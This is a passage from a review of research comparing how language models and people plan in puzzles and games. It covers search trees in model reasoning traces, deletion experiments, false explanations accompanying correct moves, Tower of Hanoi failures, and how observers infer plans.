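Each of the 27 models played every other model four times, for a total of 1,404 games. Some of the 27 were the same network at different settings, such as GPT-5 with medium and high reasoning effort. On each turn, the models received the rules and a line of text describing the position, without a picture of the board, and had to answer with the row and column of their move.

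Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, provide only a summary of their reasoning that omits intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed 9,696 complete traces from the other 14, which include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Nobody outside the companies can run the same analysis on the closed models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

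Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree, instructing it to record every move explicitly considered in the trace and to add nothing. If a model considered two first moves and named two possible replies to one of them, the tree has two branches, one of which splits in two. When a model returned to a move it had already considered, GPT-5 merged the new material into the existing branch, so the tree does not show how often this happened. *ReJump*, a similar method for other reasoning tasks, keeps that information by recording the order in which a model visits the points of a tree.

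A human annotator drew trees for 140 traces, ten from each model, that were not used to develop the instructions. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the annotator's in 98.6% of these traces and the same number of first moves in 87.9%. The two trees were identical in 75.0%, and where they differed, the median difference was one move. GPT-5 recovered 97% of the annotator's first moves but only 84% of the moves four plies deep. It added about as many deep moves as it missed, so these errors should not make the traces look shallower than they are.

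Identifying the moves a model is considering takes some judgement, because its text also includes the coordinates of pieces already on the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found nearly three times as many as the annotator had marked as moves under consideration.

### Depth, breadth and winning

Chen and colleagues measured the deepest line in each trace and averaged these depths for each model. The mean across models was 1.78 plies, less than one move and one reply. The shallowest model averaged 1.00, so it never wrote down a reply, and the deepest averaged 3.48.

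Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and it wrote larger trees and won more at the higher level. Since the network was the same, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. It is less clear how the reasoning helped, because a longer trace also gives a model more chances to read the board correctly.

When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from depth and breadth together, breadth was a reliable predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). This may be because a model that considers more squares is less likely to miss a winning move or a necessary block. But there were only 14 models, and those that considered more first moves also tended to look further ahead, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

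### Three rules for using a tree

A model may write out a long line of moves without using it to choose its own move. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared several rules that take the tree from a trace and predict which first move the model will play. Each rule scores a position s with h(s), which uses the same kinds of pattern as the human four-in-a-row model, such as pairs and threes. A higher score is better for the model whose turn it is at the start.

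The full-tree rule scores only the positions at the ends of the written lines, then works backward on the assumption that each side makes its best move:

V(s) = h(s) if the line ends at s

V(s) = the highest V(s′) if the model is to move at s

V(s) = the lowest V(s′) if the opponent is to move at s

Here s′ stands for each position that the trace reaches from s in one move. The myopic rule ignores everything after the first move:

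V(s) = h(s) for the position right after each first move

The discount rule mixes the two. Where a line continues beyond s, its value is

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest V(s′))

The discount rule takes the highest value on the model's turn and the lowest on the opponent's. Its γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the γ in the Rush Hour model. The rule is the same as the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1.

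Suppose a trace considers two first moves and two replies to each:

| First move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 and 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 6 |

Under the myopic rule, A is better because 5 is more than 3. The full-tree rule values each move as if the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, which makes B better. Under the discount rule, A is worth 5 − 4γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so A is better when γ is below two-thirds.

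Real choices vary, so every rule gives each first move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. In this example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives it 27%. With many such choices, a researcher can work out which rule predicts them better.

### Which rule predicts the moves

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced too few usable trees to analyse. For each of the other 13 models, the myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

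Chen and colleagues checked whether their fitting method favoured the myopic rule. They simulated players who followed one rule or the other on the same trees, then fitted both rules to the simulated moves. For 12 of the 13 models, the method identified the correct rule whichever one the simulated players followed. It failed only for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest moves to analyse.

The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models when Chen and colleagues changed the scoring function. They changed it because patterns taken from human play might be a poor guide to the value of later positions, which would make looking further ahead appear to worsen the predictions. They replaced these patterns with simple counts of how many pieces each player has in each possible line of four squares, and fitted the weights to each model's own choices. The best value of γ was 0 for ten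 models, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium effort. The models with nonzero values may give some weight to later positions, but even at 0.44 the discount rule would choose A in the example.

These checks don't rule out another possible bias. The 140 hand-drawn trees contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so more than three-quarters of the first moves had no written reply. The full-tree rule therefore often compares a position right after the model's own move with one in which the opponent has already replied, and the second will usually look worse for the model. If a model examines its favourite move most closely, the rule will tend to underrate that move. The original scoring function lets the value of a threat depend on whose turn it is, which may partly correct this bias. A model could also be using its lookahead in a way that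 none of these rules describes.

The list of first moves also helped predict which move a model would play. Rules that used the tree predicted better than one that scored every legal move, particularly for models that considered only a few. Some of that advantage arose because Chen and colleagues excluded turns on which the model played a move that was not in its tree. But when a model mentions only two or three squares, most of the decision has been made by the time it selects them.

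### Deleting parts of a trace

The rules show which parts of a trace predict the move, but not whether the text affects it. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by deleting parts of a model's trace and asking it to move again:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, such as describing the board, examining a particular first move or announcing the final decision. It also recorded which future moves the paragraph mentioned and how deep they were.
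2. The researchers removed the final decision, so that the model could not simply copy it, and in some conditions removed other paragraphs as well.
3. They gave the edited trace back to the model as if it were the model's own reasoning, and made it answer immediately without reasoning further.

The labels were accurate when the researchers compared them with a human annotator's on 150 paragraphs. Claude found 98.2% of the future moves the annotator had marked and gave 97.2% of those the same depth.

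For Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, the results were as follows:

| Edit to the trace | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Remove only the final decision | 2.1% |
| Also remove the largest branch for a move the model did not choose | 1.2% |
| Also remove the whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0% |
| Remove the chosen branch, then restore paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% |
| Restore the deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7% |

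The pattern was similar in all three models that Chen and colleagues tested. Removing the branch for the chosen move changed the move on 32.0% to 60.2% of turns. Restoring only that branch's shallow paragraphs reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper ones made almost no further difference.

This is strong evidence, from causal intervention, that the trace affects the model's decision and is not just an account added to a move already fixed. Yet Qwen3-Next kept its move on about two-thirds of turns even when all the paragraphs examining that move were removed. The remaining paragraphs, which described the board and looked for threats, may often have been enough to suggest the same move.

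The shallow paragraphs may work mainly because they mention the move as an option, rather than because they evaluate it. A version of the experiment that restored only the name of the move, without any comment on its merits, could distinguish between these explanations.

The shallow paragraphs may also contain the results of deeper reasoning. Suppose a model follows a line for three plies and then writes that its first move looks strong. That verdict mentions only the first move, so it counts as shallow and the researchers restore it. The model may have reached that verdict by following the long line, even though it no longer needs the line once it has written the verdict. To test this, researchers could change a reply in the middle of a trace and let the model continue from there. If the lookahead matters, later verdicts should change.

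The success of the myopic rule counts against this possibility, because moves based on verdicts from deeper lines should tend to follow those lines. However, this evidence depends on how well the full-tree rule represents lookahead. Chen and colleagues therefore show convincingly that the models barely use the deep paragraphs when choosing a move, but their evidence that writing those paragraphs had no earlier influence is weaker.

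### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

In principle, writing out its search should help a language model. Kang, Teh and Lee (*LinTree*, 2026) point out that a model can consider its whole search history at each step, whereas traditional search methods guided by a scoring function do not.

Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons why the models in the tournament made so little use of their lookahead. A model may be unable to carry values back from the end of a line of play to its beginning when the relevant sentences are far apart in a long text. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing how lines end. Or ignoring the lookahead may be sensible, because a model that often loses track of the board will describe later positions inaccurately. These explanations call for different remedies. For example, if the later positions are wrong, training a model to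 rely on them more would make its play worse until it learned to follow the board.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models search less deeply than people. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated from people's moves that they search four to six plies deep. But the models' average depth of 1.78 comes from what they wrote, so a better comparison is the average of 3.53 moves that people described in Lin's think-aloud study. That is about twice the models' average but almost the same as the depth of the deepest-searching model.

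Even that comparison is uneven, because Lin's participants were solving hard puzzles, while the models' average covers ordinary games, including turns when the only sensible move is to block. Researchers could settle much of this by giving the models the same ten puzzles. They could also fit the human planning model to the language models' moves without using the traces.

The claim that depth drives human skill also needs some qualification. Making fewer oversights helped four-in-a-row players about as much as searching deeper did, and de Groot's strong chess players described lines about as deep as those weaker players described. Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players in *Expertise in complex decision making*. Their results support his overall conclusions, although the strongest players searched faster. An earlier replication by Gobet found more differences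 between masters and weak players than de Groot had, some of which fit theories based on search and others theories based on pattern recognition. Search depth measured from what people say is therefore not a dependable sign of their skill either.

Experienced players may also be the wrong comparison for the models. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row partly because it is unlikely to appear often in models' training data. A one-step rule also gave the best predictions for people playing unfamiliar games for the first time. In that respect, the models resemble human beginners more than Chen and colleagues' contrast with human expertise suggests. Nobody has yet tested whether beginners who describe longer sequences of moves act on them.

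### Correct moves with false descriptions

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, studied a much simpler game, tic-tac-toe, in which a program can work out the best moves in all 5,478 positions. They used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, each with at most about 1.5 billion adjustable weights. They rewarded the models for legal moves, for best moves and for putting their reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for describing the board accurately.

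The strongest model chose a best move in 8% of positions before this training and in about 76% afterwards. It did about as well on positions outside the training set as on those inside it, so it had not simply memorised the answers. In complete games, the trained model never forfeited by making an illegal or unreadable move, whereas the untrained version forfeited 121 of 160.

The model's explanations were much less reliable. In one position, X had both ends of the middle row, the centre was empty and it was X's turn. The model played in the centre, which won at once, but its trace wrongly gave the reason as a win along the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. The top left corner was empty and O held the bottom right one.

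Nagar and Tan also describe a trace with an explicit plan. The model, playing O, wrote that its move would force X to block in the centre and would lead to a win for O. Both claims were false, because X already held the centre and was going to win, with two separate ways to complete a line. Nagar and Tan note that the model's move was optimal, but O had only two legal moves and both lost equally quickly, so either would have counted as optimal.

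In a third trace, the model mentioned two O pieces and a single empty square, when the board had one O and six empty squares. It again chose an optimal move, but four of the six legal moves lead to a draw with best play and the other two lose, so a random choice would be optimal two times out of three. The position with the winning centre square is the most informative of the three, because only one move was best and the model found it while giving a false reason.

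False descriptions can also come with bad moves. In another game, the model wrote that the board was full when four squares were empty, and then failed to block X from completing a column. A reader who notices an error in a trace should trust the explanation less, but cannot tell from the error alone whether the move is good or bad.

### What the measurements inside the models showed

Nagar and Tan trained probes on the models' activity at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the strongest model, the probes scored 1.00 at identifying whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, before and after reinforcement learning. They scored only 0.686 before that training and 0.684 after it at identifying the strategic situation, such as whether the player had to block or could force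 a win.

Training therefore greatly improved the model's moves without making strategic information any easier to read. In the middle layers, the stage of the game became more prominent and whose turn it was became less so. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model had learned to make better use of facts already explicit in the prompt.

The model's behaviour supports this view. Rotating or mirroring a tic-tac-toe board rotates or mirrors the best move with it. On pairs of such boards with a single best move, the model chose corresponding squares only about 60% of the time. When the prompt showed the board in typed characters instead of describing it in words, accuracy fell from about 76% to 50%. A player who reliably considered the consequences of each move should not depend so heavily on how the board is presented.

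To find out where the decision forms, Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the placement of one piece and had different best moves. They ran the model on one board from each pair and, at a single layer, replaced the activity at the position where it gives its answer with activity from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Activity from an unrelated board made the model play that board's move in only 12 cases. Replacing the activity at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

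Layer 25 therefore contains information that determines the move. But it is close to the output, so it may hold little more than the answer, and the experiment does not show how the model arrived at it. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that the probes would miss any planning that takes place while the model writes its trace. They also did not delete or change parts of the traces, so their examples show that a model can write a false account and still find the right move, but not that the move was independent of the text.

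### Training on whole lines

The mismatch between reasoning and move may depend on how a model learned to play. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained versions of a language model with seven billion weights. One version first learned to name the best move in a position immediately. Another first learned to write out the best line for the next four to six plies and how much it would gain. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

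The two versions were about equally strong, but the one trained on single moves often gave an answer that did not follow from its written reasoning. The one trained on whole lines mostly gave answers consistent with its reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first version may have already chosen a move before generating reasoning to justify it. Rewarding correct answers was evidently not enough to keep its reasoning consistent with its answers.

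Another language model judged this consistency by reading the traces and answers. Consistency makes a trace easier to follow, but a model could write a line that fits its move and still not use it. Testing whether training on whole lines makes a model act on them would require an intervention, such as deleting the later plies. Chen and colleagues propose going further by rewarding models for using their deeper lookahead.

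### Reading a trace before the move

The most useful parts of a trace for predicting a move in four-in-a-row are the list of first moves and the short verdicts on them. The deletion experiment supports relying on these, and the myopic rule predicts the choice from the same information. If a sensible move never appears in the trace, the model will probably not play it, however carefully it analyses the others.

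The longer lines of play are harder to use. Suppose a model writes that a move would make three in a row, and later writes that the opponent could answer with a block that also creates a winning threat. A person who wrote both would probably drop the move. A model that chooses by the myopic rule may still play it, because the position right after the move looks good. In that case, the trace affected the decision and its warning was correct, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the model took the warning into account.

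The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that if a reader corrects an illegal reply four plies into a line, the model will usually make the same move anyway. Correcting a false statement about the position right after the first move is more likely to change the model's choice.

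## Number puzzles and Tower of Hanoi: people's spoken steps and models' written ones

Anyone with a calculator can check every step in an arithmetic puzzle, whereas a line of play in four-in-a-row is hard to check because its value depends on what an opponent would do. In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers between 1 and 13, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Countdown is a more general version in which the target also varies. Researchers have given both puzzles to people and to language models.

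### Working forward and working backward

Suppose the numbers are 5, 6, 9 and 13. A player who works forward combines two of them, looks at what is left and continues. One attempt might be 13 + 9 = 22, then 22 + 6 = 28, then 28 − 5 = 23, which is one short of 24. The player starts again with 13 − 5 = 8, which leaves 6, 8 and 9. Then 9 − 6 = 3, and 3 × 8 = 24.

There are six pairs to start with, and each pair can give up to six results, because the order matters in subtraction and division. That makes up to 36 first steps, 18 second steps and six third steps:

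36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences

A player can also work backward from the target. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives a Countdown puzzle in which the player must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the player could save the 4 for last and try to make 8 from the other three numbers. Since 8 is 5 + 3, the player then needs 5, which is 30 − 25. This takes very little search, but only if the player guesses the last step correctly. 32 is also 28 + 4 and 36 − 4, but no calculation that uses all three of the other numbers gives 28 or 36.

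### Nearly 5,000 spoken attempts

Classic think-aloud studies involved only a few people, because coding the transcripts by hand is slow. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the coding. They asked 640 people to think aloud while solving ten Game of 24 problems each, with up to three minutes per problem. Software detected when people went quiet and reminded them to keep talking. Another 60 people solved problems without being asked to think aloud.

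A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph. Each point is the set of numbers the player has left, and each link is a calculation or a subgoal. Another program checked the graphs for impossible steps and sent faulty ones back to the model to correct.

To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours on average. All seven language models they tried matched the human coders less closely than the coders matched each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors, and it coded all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours for $74. The graphs are good enough to show what people tend to do across thousands of attempts, but any single graph may be wrong in places.

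The researchers also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 original attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. Ericsson and Simon had noted that people tend to fall silent when the work is hardest, so the sample probably lacks some of the most difficult searches.

The other group of 60 people solved the same problems without thinking aloud, so comparing the groups can help show whether thinking aloud changes how people solve problems. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems and those who did not solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average time of roughly two minutes. The same problems were hard for both groups, which supports Ericsson and Simon, but the groups could still have used different methods.

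Most people seemed to work forward in the Game of 24. Only 9% of attempts contained a spoken subgoal, and 58% of people never mentioned one. The most common subgoal was a pair of numbers whose product is 24, which is easy to remember because there are only four such pairs of whole numbers. People do seem to reason backward in Rush Hour, where the board shows what is blocking the red car, but nothing in the Game of 24 shows which calculation should come last.

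People solved 65% of the problems for which they mentioned one subgoal, compared with 53% when they mentioned none. Mentioning several made no reliable difference. Subgoals may help, or people may mention one mainly when they have already noticed a promising combination. The pattern was weaker or absent when two other models did the coding, though those models made more errors.

People had the most trouble with problems that require division, solving only 20% of them compared with 59% of the others. Of the people who failed these problems, 47% never tried dividing. Like de Groot's weaker chess players, who never mentioned the winning capture, these people failed because they did not consider the right step. People's searches also clustered around the same sequences of two or three calculations far more than random searches would, so an observer who knows these sequences could often guess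 which calculation a person will try next.

### Habits that help a model learn Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to know why some language models keep improving with practice while others soon stop. They trained two models with about three billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding them for solving Countdown puzzles. Both solved a similarly low share of the puzzles at first, but by the end Qwen solved about 60% and Llama about 30%.

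The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. As Qwen improved during training, it checked and backtracked more.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples containing the habits and then repeated the reward training, after which Llama did about as well as Qwen. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so writing more was not enough. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers helped as much as correct ones. This is strong evidence that the habits matter, at least for small models learning this puzzle.

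When the examples included all four habits, reward training made checking and backtracking more common, but subgoals and working backward rarer. People rarely mention subgoals in the Game of 24 either. With so few numbers, it may be easier to try combinations and check the results than to find a useful subgoal. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

Late in training, Qwen's text also became less informative. Earlier, the model had written comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it listed combinations without comment until it reached the target. A reader could still check the arithmetic, but the text no longer included reasons for abandoning an attempt.

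### How failed attempts read

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud with 450 traces from 15 language models on the same 30 problems. These were not puzzles but everyday problems, such as working out why a close friend is slow to answer messages. GPT-4.1 scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on 28 features of reasoning, and the researchers adjusted the scores for length. Both people (0.35) and models (0.46) scored low on working backward.

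People and models differed most clearly in their failed attempts. People's average score for logical coherence was 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. For models, the difference was only 0.18. People also talked more about their own limits when they were getting a problem wrong, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." A listener might therefore notice that a person is struggling, but a model's failed reasoning can read almost as coherently as its successful reasoning.

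However, the models spent a 71% smaller share of their written reasoning on verifying individual steps in failed traces than in successful ones. A reader may therefore learn more from whether a model checks its work than from how fluent it sounds.

The size of the difference in coherence is less certain, because GPT-4.1 may score polished prose as more coherent than transcribed speech. For problems with no definite answer, the researchers also judged answers against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they judged people's answers this way too, a rambling but reasonable answer may have been marked wrong.

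### Human thinking time and the length of a trace

An overseer might hope that a model at least writes more on problems that take people longer. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in models' traces. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes the published results for seven types of problem. Within each type, models wrote more on the problems that took people longer. Across types, arithmetic took the least time and text, and problems in which the solver had to infer how one coloured grid had changed into another took the most.

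Part of such a match could come from question length, since long questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removes the effect of question length before comparing humans and models, and the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B was still highly reliable. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning-effort setting of two GPT-OSS models did not change how well their trace lengths matched human response times.

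Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that a correlation does not show that models and people reason alike. When they made GPT-OSS-120B write longer traces, shorter traces or none at all on six of the original tasks, its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much for two-digit sums as for single-digit ones, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired such problems with longer solutions.

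The first result shows that the model often did not need the text to find the answer, much as models in four-in-a-row barely used the deeper lines they had written. But the length of the text could still track human difficulty. The addition result challenges that link more directly, though it comes from only 12 sums. A long trace is some evidence that people would also find the problem hard, but it gives little evidence about whether the reason would be the same.

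### Tower of Hanoi and the collapse of 2025

The Tower of Hanoi is useful for comparing people and models because a researcher can make it harder by adding a disc without changing the rules. A person can solve it by stacking goals. As with three discs, each tower requires moving a smaller one out of the way first. If M(n) is the number of moves needed for n discs,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

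Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

This strategy puts the greatest load on memory before the first move and again just after the largest disc moves, when the player has to build a new stack of goals. With five discs, the second point is just before the 17th move. A player who loses track of one goal may move the smallest disc to the wrong peg. Every later move can then be legal and follow the same pattern, but the tower ends up in the wrong place. An observer who knows the strategy can therefore predict where a person is most likely to pause or make a mistake.

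In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models towers of increasing size and used a simulator to check every move. They accepted any legal solution, however long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, was nearly perfect with five discs, but models began to fail at around eight, and their accuracy then fell to almost zero. Near that point, they also started to write shorter traces, although most were well below the length limit.

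When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models only had to carry it out, yet they failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble following exact logical steps as well as finding a solution.

Critics replied that the largest towers require more text than the 64,000 tokens the models could produce. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, a solution for 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens, so no model could have finished it. But a solution for eight discs needs only about 2,600. In one case, Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves on a 12-disc tower, long before it could have reached the limit.

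There is a better reason to doubt that the collapse reveals a sudden loss of reasoning. A single illegal move spoils the whole solution. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of solving the tower is

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If p is 99%, a model would solve five discs 73% of the time, eight discs 8% of the time and ten discs almost never. A small, constant rate of slips can therefore look like a collapse. It would also explain why giving models the method did not help, since they would still slip while carrying it out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's error rate was not constant. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with 12.

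Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. When the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so failing to solve it shouldn't count against a model. This objection is correct but doesn't explain all the failures, because Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

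How researchers divide up the task also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a planner that makes several calls to a language model, each with a separate role, such as proposing moves, checking for errors or predicting the next position. They report strong results on the Tower of Hanoi, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from asking a model to do all of this in one long text.

### Sliding tiles

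Schepanowski and Ling (November 2025) reported similar difficulties with the 8-puzzle in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and none needs more than 31 moves. Four models tried 50 puzzles. They were not allowed to write and run code, which would have made the task easy.

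GPT-5-Thinking did best on first attempts, solving 30% of the puzzles after seeing worked examples of a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Those two models failed most often by making an illegal move, usually a sign that the model had lost track of the board. GPT-5-Thinking solved more puzzles when the researchers let it try again, described its mistake and told it the length of the shortest solution.

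The researchers then removed that difficulty by giving the models a list of the legal moves, asking for one move at a time and updating the board after each. The models had up to 50 moves per puzzle, but none of them solved any. They looped or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning. However, the new procedure made planning harder in one respect, because the model had to plan afresh at each request, seeing only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. A person who forgot their plan after every move might also go in circles. GPT-5-Thinking had solved almost a third of the puzzles when it could write out a whole solution but solved none one move at a time, so its failure probably reflects both the procedure and its ability.

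### Which planning skills improve

The failures of these 2025 models do not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do on the same puzzles. Progress may be uneven across the skills that planning requires. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller open models, with up to 27 billion weights, on 1,040 planning questions. Some questions were about which actions were possible or what an action would change. Others were about whether a goal could be reached or what must happen on every route to it.

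The researchers found that two separate abilities explained the results better than one. In their model, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

P(correct) = P(success on the first ability) × P(success on the second)

Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did much better on questions about individual actions and their effects, but improved little on questions about what can be reached. If a model has a 90% chance of getting the first part right and a 20% chance of getting the second part right, it correctly answers a question that requires both only 18% of the time, and improving the first ability alone can't raise that above 20%. Sokoban depends heavily on the second ability, because the player has to recognise when a position has become impossible to solve. The leading models of 2026 may no longer have this weakness, but a high score on questions about single moves would not be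 enough to show that.

### Whether models err where people err

People who supervise a planner tend to look hardest at the steps they would find difficult themselves. This works if models and people make similar mistakes. De Varda and colleagues concluded that the models they tested closely resembled people in which problems they solved and how much effort the problems took.

Most people find the five-disc tower very hard, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The same model failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes about a third as many moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, an overseer would need to know how familiar the model is with a puzzle, and couldn't judge that from the puzzle's length or apparent difficulty.

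Some model errors have no close human counterpart. A model solving a sliding puzzle in text can describe a move that a physical puzzle would prevent, and it may carry on as if the move had worked. An overseer might not think to look for illegal moves, but a simple program can catch every one.

Other errors look human but may have a different cause. People playing Rush Hour often undid their last move when they were far from a solution, and the Sokoban network walked in circles while it improved its plan. The language models in the 8-puzzle looped without getting closer to the goal. Someone who saw only the moves could easily mistake all three for the same kind of confusion.

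The Game of 24 would allow a more exact comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues know which of their 200 problems people fail, and that many of the people who fail them never try division. Researchers could give the same problems to current models and see whether the models also overlook division, or try every operation and make their mistakes somewhere else.

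## Whether people can supervise a planner by watching it

If an overseer cannot assume that a planner will make human mistakes, they have to find out what that particular planner is about to do. The easiest way is to watch it, as people do every day to work out each other's plans. Researchers have studied how people do this, how well the skill carries over to trained agents, and what people can learn by reading a model's written reasoning instead of watching it act.

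### Inferring a goal from moves

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers run planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and looks for moves that would achieve it. An observer starts with the moves and looks for a goal that would make them sensible, expecting the actor to plan approximately rationally given what the actor believes. In symbols,

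P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal)

A goal is more believable if someone who had it would probably make the observed moves, and if it seemed likely to begin with. Suppose a person is in the middle of a corridor with a library at one end and a café at the other. An observer thinks the person is equally likely to want either, and that people step towards their goal 80% of the time. After one step towards the library, the probability that the person wants the library is 80%. After two, it is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%.

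The same reasoning can reveal a goal that isn't in view. Imagine a student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese one and comes back to the Korean truck. Someone who most wanted Korean food would have stopped at the first truck, and someone who preferred Lebanese food would not have come back. The observer can conclude that the student was hoping to find a third truck.

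Knowing an agent's goal also helps people predict its actions. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used a model of this kind to infer an agent's goal in a simple animated world and predict what it would do in new situations or when its surroundings changed.

The method works only if what is sensible for the actor also looks sensible to the observer. When the Sokoban network walks in a loop to gain time for planning, its steps look unlikely under every goal the observer can think of, so the observer can't use them to tell which goal it has. People who see a deliberate movement with no outside purpose, such as a dance, tend to conclude that the movement is the goal, which would be wrong here. Even knowing the goal may be of little use. Everyone who watches Rush Hour knows that the player wants to free the red car, but they can't tell from that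 which car will move next.

### What a pause suggests

People also draw conclusions from how long someone pauses before a move. Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues studied this with Rush Hour puzzles in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation* (2023). They told 120 people about a character called Alex, who solves each puzzle mentally, says "Got it!" and then plays the solution. Participants saw only the puzzle, which stayed still during the pause and then moved through the shortest solution. They used a slider to rate how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. Each of the 12 puzzles appeared with three different pauses of 2.5 to 60 seconds, and 40 people judged each of the 36 videos. Another 120 people saw pauses of one to ten seconds and judged how much of the solution Alex remembered from an earlier attempt.

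Berke and colleagues predicted these judgements with a model of an observer who expects Alex to think efficiently. The imagined Alex works backward from the red car through subgoals, as in the AND-OR tree, but tends to prefer whatever looks easiest:

cost of clearing an obstacle = cost of the cheapest move that clears it

cost of a move = 1 + cost of clearing everything in its way

The model adds a penalty if the move would block a later one. In the earlier example, moving Car 1 down has a score of 1, while moving it up has a score of 3 because Car 2 and Car 3 must move first. The imagined Alex prefers lower scores and will therefore usually choose the downward move. It takes about 1.8 seconds to consider each move, an estimate based on five people who each solved four puzzles in their heads. If a puzzle requires ten such steps, Alex should need about 18 seconds. A pause of 30 seconds would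 suggest that Alex was daydreaming, while one of only three seconds would suggest Alex was relying on memory.

The researchers compared this model with two others. One assumes that Alex searches every possible move in turn, without favouring promising ones. The other ignores thinking and counts only the moves in the solution. The correlations with people's average judgements were as follows:

| What the observer is assumed to consider | Daydreaming | Remembering |
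|---|---|---|
| Efficient thinking | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Search through every move in turn | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

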